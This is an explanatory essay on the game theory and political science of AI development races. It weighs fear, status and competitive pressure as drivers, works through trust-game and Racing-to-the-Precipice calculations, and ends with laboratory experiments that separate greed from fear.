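Schweller objects that states have nothing to fear if all of them want only security, which seems to undermine the argument. Glaser replies that they can't be sure what the others want. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, he explains how states that seek only security can still compete and even go to war. Andrew Kydd modelled how this could happen between rational states in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997).

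Two AI developers could end up racing even though both would prefer joint restraint. In this example, both are security-seekers in the trust game, where restraint is the better choice if the other side is at least 50% likely to hold back. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is greedy and will race whatever happens. Each also thinks that a security-seeking rival is only 70% likely to hold back, because that rival has doubts too. Each therefore puts the chance that the other will hold back at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly below the 50% needed, so both race.

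Its rival has to work out why it raced. A greedy developer was certain to race, while a security-seeking one had a 30% chance of racing, so the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer is greedy rises from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 59%. Even if the rival now felt sure that any security-seeker would hold back, it would see only a 41% chance of restraint, so it races as well. Each developer has then given the other evidence of greed, although neither is greedy in this example.

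The developers may not be able to avoid this just by talking to each other, because words are weak evidence when either side might be greedy. A greedy developer also benefits when its rival holds back, so it would give the same assurances as a security-seeker. Talking might be enough if coordination were really their only problem. Fearon doubted that a small number of states would have much trouble in a trust game in that case.

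Kydd argued in another article, *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), that security-seekers can usually find ways to show that they are harmless. If he is right, a long race is some evidence that at least one side is greedy, since security-seekers ought to have found a way out of it. That evidence is weaker for AI than for armies, because outsiders struggle to tell what an AI system is for. Schweller's objection is therefore stronger where motives are easy to reveal.

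### Whether fear can be satisfied

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued that states can never be sure how much power they will need to be safe, so the safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else. A frightened state would then try to expand whenever the likely losses were acceptable, and would be very hard to tell apart from a greedy one.

Jervis gives reasons why fear might keep growing. States that acquire territory to protect what they have must then protect the new territory. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that the "gateways of India" his generals wanted to guard kept getting further from India. The same can happen with influence, since a more powerful state takes on more commitments and needs still more power to meet them. Similarly, an AI company that borrows heavily to stay ahead may need to stay ahead to repay its debts.

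Defensive realists, who think states are usually safer with limited power, reply that expansion often provokes the dangers it is meant to prevent. A state with strength 40 may be quite safe among three rivals with strength 20 each if they don't trust one another. If it grows to 50 and frightens them into an alliance, it faces a combined strength of 60. By this argument, a state that understands its situation will stop expanding before others unite against it, even if it is still somewhat afraid.

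Which side is right about AI depends largely on whether others would have time to respond to a leader's bid for supremacy. If the leader could stay only a few months ahead, its bid would give rivals a reason to work together and governments a reason to intervene. If it could reach a position that no alliance could challenge, Mearsheimer's reasoning would be stronger, because everyone else would have more reason to be afraid even if the leader no longer was.

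The disagreement also affects which game the developers are playing. Frightened developers are in a trust game if they expect joint restraint to keep them safe, but in a prisoner's dilemma if they think only winning can.

### How reassurance could slow the race

If fear drives the race and the developers would feel safe under joint restraint, credible reassurance should slow the race. In the trust game, a developer that thinks its rival is 40% likely to hold back will race, but it will stop if good evidence raises that estimate to 60%. Jervis describes an insecure state as one that will reduce its arms if others conciliate it and confront them if they confront it. Threats that might restrain a greedy rival could therefore make a frightened one race harder.

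Evidence that a developer is seeking security has to be hard for a greedy developer to fake, such as a sacrifice that only a security-seeker would make or a report from inspectors who can't easily be deceived. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't judge each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Her colleague Brundage replies that fast races make developers cut corners on safety. Inspection would reduce the uncertainty without encouraging developers to cut corners, if governments and companies could agree to it.

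Reassurance can also work by reducing the harm of wrongly trusting a rival. Jervis discusses a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they emigrated. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, because they would no longer need to leave early for fear of being among the last. Guaranteeing developers who held back access to the leader's systems could similarly reduce the fear incentive by raising S, the payoff for holding back when a rival does not. With a greedy rival, however, it might only turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken.

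Evidence of good intentions is not enough to solve a commitment problem, because intentions don't cause it. Fearon suggests that a rising state may avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to the other side. For an AI developer, this could mean accepting a cap on its computing power or giving others some control over it. A developer seeking security would have reason to accept such limits if they applied to its rivals too and left nobody able to dominate it. If it had reliable guarantees of both and still raced as hard as before, fear of losing power would not explain its conduct well.

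## The case that status drives the race

A developer that kept racing after it had such guarantees might be driven by greed or by a desire to come first. People who think status drives the race believe that its leaders measure their success against their rivals', so even a safe and profitable second place would feel like a defeat.

### Wanting more than others have

Jean-Jacques Rousseau called this wish *amour-propre* in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). He contrasted it with *amour de soi*, the concern for one's own preservation that people share with other animals. He thought amour-propre develops only in society, and that it began when people gathered to sing and dance, noticed who did so best, and started to want others to notice them. He also thought that the rich and powerful value what they have only because others lack it, and would stop being happy if the people were no longer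 miserable.

The same book contains the hunting story behind the name "stag hunt". A group can catch a deer only if all the hunters stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a passing hare. Nobody in the story minds how much of the deer the others will eat. A hunter with amour-propre would mind, and might rather have a hare while the others go hungry than an equal share of a deer.

The economist Thorstein Veblen applied a similar idea to money in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the source of the phrase "conspicuous consumption". If people wanted wealth only for comfort, he argued, a rich enough society could satisfy them. But they want to have more than their neighbours, and no general rise in wealth can give that to everybody. Someone who wants status may be content with ten houses if the neighbours have five, whereas a person with the greed that Aristotle called insatiable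 would still want an eleventh.

### Why there is only one first place

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional goods* for things such as top jobs, which stay scarce however rich a society becomes. He compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Economists now often use the term for any good whose value to one person depends on how much of it others have. Two AI developers can both become richer, and can both become safer by cooperating, but only one can be first.

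The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people give up pay for rank at work. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) summarise his evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* Firms pay their most productive workers less than they contribute and their least productive workers more. Frank explains that the best workers accept lower pay to stay at the top of their own firm.

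People care more about being ahead in some things than in others. In surveys that Anderson and colleagues review, many people preferred earning more than others to earning more in absolute terms. They cared much less about having more vacation than others, and less about being ahead in health and safety than in income or home size. People seem to compete mainly over what others can see. If AI developers do the same, they will put too much effort into impressive models and too little into precautions that few outsiders notice, even if they value safety as much as anyone.

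Perhaps people can escape one status contest by choosing another. Crooked Timber's *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006) quotes, but does not accept, an argument that punk rockers compete over authenticity and economics professors over articles in obscure journals, so nobody has to be the loser in one contest that includes everyone. One AI developer could take pride in having the safest model and another in having the most popular one, but that would slow the race only if both stopped caring who builds the most capable AI first.

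### How a concern for rank changes the game

Suppose a developer's satisfaction is its own payoff minus *b* times its rival's payoff. When *b* is 0, the developer cares only about its own payoff, and when *b* is 1, it cares only about the gap between the two payoffs.

In the trust game with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, joint restraint gives each developer 3, so its satisfaction is 3 − 3*b*. A developer that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0, so its satisfaction is 2 whatever *b* is. Racing alone is therefore better once *b* exceeds 1/3. Compared with joint restraint, it lowers the developer's own payoff by 1 and its rival's by 3, which is worthwhile for any developer willing to give up more than a third of a unit to reduce its rival's payoff by one unit.

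The fear incentive also grows with *b*. Joint racing is worth 1 − *b*, and holding back while the rival races is worth −2*b*, so the difference is 1 + *b*. The table gives a developer's satisfaction for several values of *b*, assuming its rival has the same *b*.

| *b* | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Restraint pays if the chance that the other holds back is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
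| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | at least 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | at least 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | (never pays) |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | (never pays) |

At *b* = 0.5, concern for rank turns the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, although no material payoff has changed. With a weaker concern for rank (*b* = 0.2), it is still a trust game, but cooperation is harder because each developer needs to be 75% sure that the other will cooperate, instead of 50%.

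One status-seeker is enough to start this race. A developer with a *b* of 0.5 will race whatever its rival does. Even if the rival cares only about its own payoff, it then gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too.

Binding agreements can still help for any *b* between 1/3 and 1, because both developers would prefer enforced joint restraint to a race. Frank defended some limits on workers' choices, such as safety regulations, on similar grounds. At *b* = 1, however, an agreement would benefit neither developer, because the gap between them is zero whether both hold back or both race.

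### Evidence that people want status for itself

The size of *b* is a question for psychology. Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. They reviewed research from several fields to test whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive. By their criteria, status had to affect people's long-term well-being and health, guide many kinds of behaviour, matter independently of other motives, and matter to people of different cultures, ages and personalities.

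"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" concludes that the desire for status passes all four tests. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status were, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Business students who gained status when they moved from school to work became happier, and those who lost it became less happy. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries linked feeling respected to well-being in every region.

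Those results are mostly correlations, and happy people may also earn more respect. But in one experiment, researchers changed how participants saw their own status by asking them to imagine meeting someone of high or low status. Those who felt higher in status then reported greater well-being.

Gaining status doesn't seem to satisfy the desire for it. In a negotiation experiment, researchers described some participants as highly respected, and those participants cared more about winning their opponent's respect than the others did. Another study found that people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. If this is also true of AI developers, the leader may race harder than its challengers when it risks losing its lead.

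Wanting respect is not quite the same as wanting to be first, since a group can respect all its members. *Striving for superiority*, an experiment with 226 participants, reports that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it, as a positive *b* would predict.

Anderson and colleagues' case is weakest on whether the desire for status is independent of other motives. They concentrated on whether people want status only in order to belong, and found that status matters even when researchers account for social acceptance. They did not do the same for money or safety, although high status often brings both. They acknowledge this when they list better access to scarce resources among its rewards.

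### Dominance and prestige

Psychologists distinguish two ways to gain rank, both of which occur in human societies (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2022). *Dominance* is rank gained by intimidating or coercing others. *Prestige* is rank that others give freely to someone whose skill or help they value, and it is what Anderson and colleagues mean by status.

A developer that wants dominance needs the power to make others comply, and would keep expanding even if it were safe, so in practice it would look like a greedy actor. A developer that wants prestige depends on admirers, who can stop admiring it if they come to see its conduct as reckless. It will seek power only if the people it wants to impress admire power, and those people may not be its rivals. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019) discusses work in which Jack Levy and Andrew Greve argue that Japan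 fought China in 1894–95 mainly so that the European powers would recognise it as one of them. China could not have given Japan that recognition by reassuring it.

### States that fight for rank

People often attribute the Apollo programme and the Anglo-German naval race to prestige. Several political scientists think such motives are much more widespread. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow studied wars since 1648 and found that standing was a far more common motive than security. His figures depend on his own judgement of why leaders went to war, which is often the point in dispute.

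Wohlforth argues in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* that people care about relative status for its own sake, and that great powers clash over it most when they are evenly matched, because each can then plausibly claim a higher place than the others allow it. When one state is far ahead, the ranking is clear. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (2009) gives a mathematical model with a similar result for individuals. When the poorest people in the model become richer, they put more pressure on those in the middle, who can end up worse off even if their own incomes have risen.

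By this reasoning, AI developers should compete hardest when they are nearly level, but so should developers who fear being dominated. A better test would be how they respond to a close but harmless rival, such as a trusted ally. Developers who only feared domination could let the ally finish first, so racing to beat it would suggest that they wanted to finish first themselves.

According to *The Status of Status in World Politics*, Michelle Murray argues in *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* that spirals of conflict begin mainly when established powers refuse to recognise the status that rising powers claim. Her view leaves more room for agreement than Wohlforth's. Several states can be great powers at once, so a challenger that wants acceptance as an equal is easier to satisfy than one that wants to be first.

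In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon (2016) tested the link between status and conflict statistically. He inferred each state's status from the diplomats other states sent to it, giving more weight to high-status senders. A state has a *status deficit* if it ranks lower than its material strength would lead it to expect. Renshon found that states with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. He also found that starting a dispute, and winning one, raised a state's status over the following five and ten years.

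The second finding has not held up well. *Status from fighting?* (Ward 2020) argued that Renshon had wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between a state's material strength and changes in its diplomatic rank. When Ward corrected for this, the apparent benefit of starting disputes disappeared and the benefit of winning them shrank. States might still fight because they expect to gain status, but they would often not get it.

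Robert Trager, in the discussion by Levy and colleagues, raises a different problem with the link between status deficits and conflict. A dissatisfied state is by definition powerful for its status, so it may behave differently because it is powerful, not because it feels slighted. Renshon accounted for material strength, but Ward's criticism shows that the results can depend heavily on how this is done.

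### Is status only a means?

Even a reliable link between status and conflict wouldn't show that states want status for its own sake. Renshon explains his findings by arguing that fighting for status often makes strategic sense, because other states defer to those with high status. If he is right, a state may seek status mainly for the security or wealth it brings, in which case its underlying motive would be fear or greed.

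Leaders' words alone don't show whether status or fear drives them. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to "take second place among the Powers". Renshon thinks that Russia's leaders saw the crisis as mostly about status. Levy and William Mulligan think the leaders feared that giving way would damage Russia's reputation for firmness and shift the balance of power against it. They note that when Sazonov reported to the tsar the next day, he stressed the balance of power and said little about honour. An AI executive who says that his company must not come second could also be driven by either status or fear.

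The best reply to the objection is that people sometimes give up money for rank that brings them nothing else. In a survey of 1,500 office workers that Anderson and colleagues cite, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title. This is suggestive, but the choice was hypothetical, and a better title might help someone get a better-paid job later. *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004), by Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler, describes a cleaner test, in which some participants gave up a chance of winning money to gain a mark of status with no monetary value.

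Lilach Gilady argues in *The Price of Prestige* (2018) that strategic need can't explain why some states buy aircraft carriers. But a sceptic can usually imagine some military use for a ship, so the laboratory evidence for a status motive is stronger. It shows a desire for status independent of money, at least in some people and for modest sums. It doesn't show that a company or a state would risk a catastrophe to satisfy that desire.

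### Freezing the ranking

Suppose that an agreement to slow down would give the leading developer a payoff of 4 and the challenger 2, while a race would give each of them 1. Both would gain materially from the agreement. But if each has a *b* of 0.5, and so subtracts half the other's payoff from its own, the agreement is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to the leader and 2 − 2 = 0 to the challenger, while the race is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to each. The challenger would rather race, even though this halves its own payoff, because it would no longer be behind.

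If status drives the race, a slowdown that freezes the ranking may satisfy the leader and offend the challenger. Rules requiring all competitors to move at the same pace would have this problem if they preserved the leader's advantage. Sharing credit might ease it, but the leader may not want to share. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* examines why the United States denied Japan's claim to equal status in the decades before the Second World War. It suggests that states may refuse such claims because they are anxious about their own position, have conflicting interests, or fear undermining the ideas on which the existing order rests.

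Leaving the ranking vague might help, because neither side would have to accept second place. Beaumont, whose dissertation covers the American position in the nuclear arms talks of 1969 to 1980, considers ambiguity about status worth protecting. Wohlforth thinks it causes clashes. Both could be right, since rivals have less to fight over when each believes it is ahead than when each believes the other is denying it its place.

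Status can also reward restraint. Chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for prestige by giving their possessions away. In laboratory games that Anderson and colleagues describe, players who gave more to their group gained more respect. If each developer that held back received honour worth 1 unit from admirers, the prisoner's dilemma at *b* = 0.5 would become a trust game again (ignoring any envy of the other's honour). Joint restraint would then be worth 2.5, while racing alone would still be worth 2.

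However, players in those games gave more when others could see their contributions. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the desire for status may make people care more about looking generous than being generous. A developer could be honoured for publicly pledging to slow down while it secretly trained its next model, so the honour would have to depend on restraint that outsiders could check.

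## The case that competition drives the race whatever the motives

People who blame competition for the race think a cautious developer could lose customers, investors and engineers to less cautious rivals whatever its reasons for caution, including a wish to be honoured for its restraint. In their view, competition between rivals with no authority above them rewards racing and drives out those that hold back, so replacing the people in charge would change little.

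### How competition selects racers

Waltz based his theory of world politics on an argument of this kind. He compared states to firms in a market. Unprofitable firms go bankrupt, so profitable ones fill the market even if not every firm is good at making a profit. Similarly, he argued, states that neglect their security suffer for it, and the rest copy the states that succeed.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more general version in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters no farm earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But if one farmer switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others are then tempted to do the same, and if they all do,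 every farm is back to earning nothing. This can happen even if no farmer wants a dirty lake or is unusually greedy.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in success. Hendrycks thinks competition between AI developers meets these conditions. Developers that give their systems more freedom and spend less time checking them may get ahead, and others will then copy them or lose influence.

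Suppose reckless developers start with 10% of the industry's computing power and double it every year, while cautious ones start with 90% and increase it by 50% every year. After eight years, the reckless developers have about 53% of the total, even though nobody has changed their mind about safety. An observer might then mistake the recklessness of the most successful developers for a trait typical of everyone who builds AI.

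Selection of this kind takes time and works best with many competitors. Waltz noted that few states die, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers, which may not have enough time for selection to work. So competition probably affects them mostly by making them expect to be eliminated if they fall behind, rather than by actually eliminating them. That makes this explanation hard to separate from the one based on fear of losing power. The difference is that a developer needs to keep up for almost any purpose, including making AI safe, so it may race even if it doesn't value its position for its own sake.

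### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety such competitors would give up. In its model, several teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

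A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's *enmity* towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The cut raises the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = μ/(en). With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. Each team is less likely to win in a larger field, so it has less reason to take precautions.

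If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. Overtaking is worthwhile if Δ is less than se, so the leader keeps its lead only if its safety level is no higher than Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, that limit is 0.2, which gives the leader's AI an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

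The chances of disaster below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, can see that cutting safety could decide the race. But Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams makes disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

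This need not contradict Altman's complaint about racing in a fog, because his complaint and the model involve different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that a rival is willing to hold back can calm a developer in a trust game, but learning that the rival is only a month behind may alarm it. Inspectors who reported both might therefore do some harm as well as good.

### Racing for something worth less than nothing

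Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. They found that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety.

To see why, consider a simplified contest in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals is certain to win, so going faster doesn't improve its chance. If one of two equal firms goes 1% faster, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.25%, a relative gain of about 0.5%. If one of five equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 20% to about 20.16%, a relative gain of about 0.8%. The relative gain is larger with more rivals because together they hold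 more of the chance of winning, which the firm can take from them by going faster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level, and that firms still race above that level. Suppose building AGI has a 70% chance of gaining the builder 30 and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses 100. Building it is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = −9, so a firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, with the same risk, standing aside is worth −0.3 × 100 = −30, so the firm does better by trying to get there first. Dziuda gives this explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, which connects it to AI leaders who warn of catastrophe while investing billions.

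A worse catastrophe need not deter such a firm. If it lowered everyone's payoff by 1,000, building AGI would be worth −279 and standing aside −300, so the firm would still be 21 better off by building. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general point that the risk is part of every player's payoff whoever wins, so it cancels out when they decide how soon to act.

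That conclusion depends on the firm adding nothing to the danger. Suppose racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 35%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, racing would be worth 0.65 × 30 − 0.35 × 1,000 = −330.5, and the firm would do better to stand aside. An AI leader who says that somebody else will build it anyway is therefore claiming both that rivals won't stop and that one more racer makes little difference to the risk. The second claim is doubtful for a company near the front, since its progress gives the others a reason to hurry.

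Competition also does not always make firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, but also that firms may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. The competition view therefore requires a large reward for being early as well as several competitors.

### What one company's restraint achieves

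Even if competition sets the pace, one company may be able to slow the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

The simplified contest shows one way this can happen. If two firms both have a speed of 10, one more unit raises a firm's chance of winning by about 2.4 percentage points. If the rival has committed to a speed of 2, the same unit adds only about 1.3 points, because the firm is already very likely to win, so the firm has less reason to take that unit from its safety budget. The commitment has to be credible, because a firm that expected its rival to speed up again would keep its own speed.

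Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about restraint by one company. In his model, the winner gets a prize, and each lab also keeps some value if it survives, whoever wins. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times that value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. If one lab slows down a lot, the others also slow down, but by less. This is much less safe than applying the same limit to all three.

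In Gan's illustration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If the labs still chose separately but arriving early no longer helped them win, they would take 55 months, with a 12% chance. In this calculation, removing the reward for speed achieves most of what the common rule does, even though each lab still ignores most of the danger it causes to the others.

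Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the reward for speed at whatever level makes the labs race as fast as he assumes, so these numbers are not forecasts. With a starting risk of 25%, removing the reward for speed achieves about 69% of the improvement instead of 91%. His conclusion that the contest matters a great deal is therefore partly built into his assumptions. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful because both cases start from the same assumptions.

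### Where the motives went

The political scientist Alexander Wendt disputed the idea that the situation alone makes states compete. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that states learn whom to fear from how they have treated each other, not from the absence of a world government. He pointed out that the United States viewed British missiles differently from Soviet ones, although both could destroy American cities.

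Armstrong and colleagues' model is open to the same objection, because enmity is one of its inputs. In the two-team race where each team knows both teams' capabilities, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. A team that didn't mind who won would have no reason to cut safety. Similarly, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. How unacceptable that seems depends on who the rival is and what officials think it would do with its lead.

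Defenders of the competition view can reply that enmity in the model doesn't have to be a feeling. A company that cares only about its own profits, and would go bankrupt if it lost, gets nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster, so its enmity is 1 even if its managers get on well with the rival's. An enmity of 1 could also describe a government that expects conquest or a founder who can't bear to come second. The model can therefore show that the race doesn't depend on any particular motive, but motives still matter in it because weaker ones would make the race safer.

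Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that even a very weak motive is enough to drive a race if a small lead decides the contest. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and two equally fast developers each have a 50% chance of winning. If the slightly faster one is certain to win, a developer can gain about 0.5 by loosening its precautions a little. If that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the developer's expected loss rises by only about 0.1. The rival then loosens its own precautions to catch up and get ahead, and the cycle repeats. By the time the chance of catastrophe has risen by 10 percentage points, each developer has an expected loss of 10, and neither has gained a lead.

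In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe depends on the developer that takes the fewest precautions. Once one developer has taken a risk, the others add nothing to the danger by matching it, and they would lose ground if they didn't. All of them therefore become equally reckless, at a level that depends on the developer that values winning most. Having responsible people in charge of most AI developers would not prevent this. But one person's motives can matter a great deal if that person is the competitor who values winning most.

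In Polborn's model, two competitors are typically the most dangerous number, and adding more makes them more careful. Armstrong and colleagues generally find the opposite, mainly because they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team in a large field can expect that its own lack of precautions probably won't matter. In Polborn's model, a developer that becomes the most reckless endangers everyone even if it loses, and it is less likely to win by taking extra risk when it has many competitors. Whether merging AI companies would make the race safer therefore depends partly on whether a company that is behind can still cause a catastrophe.

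### Can belief in a race create one?

Wendt's argument suggests that states could talk themselves into a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could help start one. They thought the description could do harm even if nobody was racing, because people who think they are in a race have less patience for debates about safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American claims of a race with China to superintelligence went beyond the evidence that China was racing.

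In the trust game from the first section, where restraint is worthwhile if the other side is at least 50% likely to hold back, a false belief can start a race. Suppose two countries each put that likelihood at 60%, so both hold back. Speeches about the other country's secret plans then lower one country's estimate to 45%. It starts to race, the other sees this and races too, and the speeches, which were false when given, become true.

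In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side races whatever it believes about the other, so talk of a race changes nothing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the think tank RAND, begins with such a game between the United States and China. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. People who disagree about whether talk of a race matters therefore largely disagree about which game the countries are in.

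What leaders say could also change the payoffs. If they persuade the public that second place means subjugation, they lower S, the payoff for holding back while the other side races, and each side then needs more trust in the other to hold back. If they persuade people that victory would bring lasting supremacy, they raise T, the payoff for racing alone. Raising T from 2 to 4 would turn the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, and correcting the original false belief would no longer be enough to stop the race.

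The argument that talk of a race creates the race is more convincing for governments than for companies. A company can see its rivals' products and the customers it is losing to them. A government has to infer another government's intentions from secret programmes and ambiguous budgets, so it is more easily influenced by stories about a race. But once both governments are racing, they behave the same way whether the belief caused the race or merely described it. The best evidence would come from before the talk began, and would show whether a rival was already racing.

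### Rules instead of character

If competition drives the race, appeals to the character of AI leaders will fail. A chief executive moved by such an appeal can slow the company down, but it will then lose ground to rivals, and its investors may replace the chief executive. By the same reasoning, a company founded to be more careful than its rivals will become more like them as it competes, unless it finds a way to slow them too.

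Rules that bind every competitor could succeed where appeals fail, because they change how much competitors gain from racing. In Alexander's lake, a $300 monthly fine for running a farm without a filter would get even the most selfish farmer to switch his back on. He would also have reason to vote for the fine, since he earns $700 if everyone obeys it and nothing if everyone pollutes. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that AI companies may ask for regulation because common limits would reduce the pressure on them to give up safety. They could want such limits without being generous or plotting against start-ups.

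To slow the race, a rule has to limit speed itself. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from speeding up as before. In his model, requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster.

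The rule also has to bind the most reckless competitor, because in Polborn's model a single exempt developer could pull the rest down to its own level of caution. A government can impose such a rule on the companies in its territory. Countries have no government above them, so they would have to enforce a rule on each other, though in some models, including the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals would keep to a pause under certain conditions without an enforced rule. A developer that races only because of competition should support a rule that reliably binds all its rivals, even if it would never slow down alone. If it opposed such a rule and had no good reason to think the rule would do harm, competition would be a poor explanation of why it races.

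## Greed and fear separated in laboratory experiments

In a real race, a competitor can usually gain by exploiting a rival's restraint and lose if the rival exploits its own restraint, so its behavior rarely shows which incentive matters more. Experimenters can separate the two because they set the payoffs. They can change the greed incentive (T − R) while keeping the fear incentive (P − S) fixed, or the reverse, and count how many people still cooperate.

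### Removing one incentive

Some experiments use a group project that needs a minimum number of contributors. Suppose five people have $5 each, and everyone gets $10 if at least three contribute their $5. If fewer contribute, the contributors lose their money. A player may keep the $5 out of fear that too few others will contribute, or out of greed, expecting that enough others will contribute anyway.

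Refunding contributors when the project fails removes the fear, and making everyone pay when it succeeds removes the greed. The table shows what a player gains or loses by contributing instead of keeping the $5.

| How many of the other four contribute | Standard rules | Refund if the project fails | Everyone pays if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −$5 | $0 | −$5 |
| 2 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
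| 3 or 4 | −$5 | −$5 | $0 |

The refund makes the game resemble chicken, because a player who expects three others to contribute does better by keeping the money. Enforced payment makes it resemble a trust game, because a player who expects the others to contribute loses nothing by joining them.

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested the refund and enforced payment in three experiments. They expected the refund to undermine itself, because players who thought it would persuade others to pay could keep their own money. The refund did no better than the standard rules, while enforced payment raised contributions significantly. Players' expectations of each other gave this explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues thought a complete explanation also had to include players' motives.

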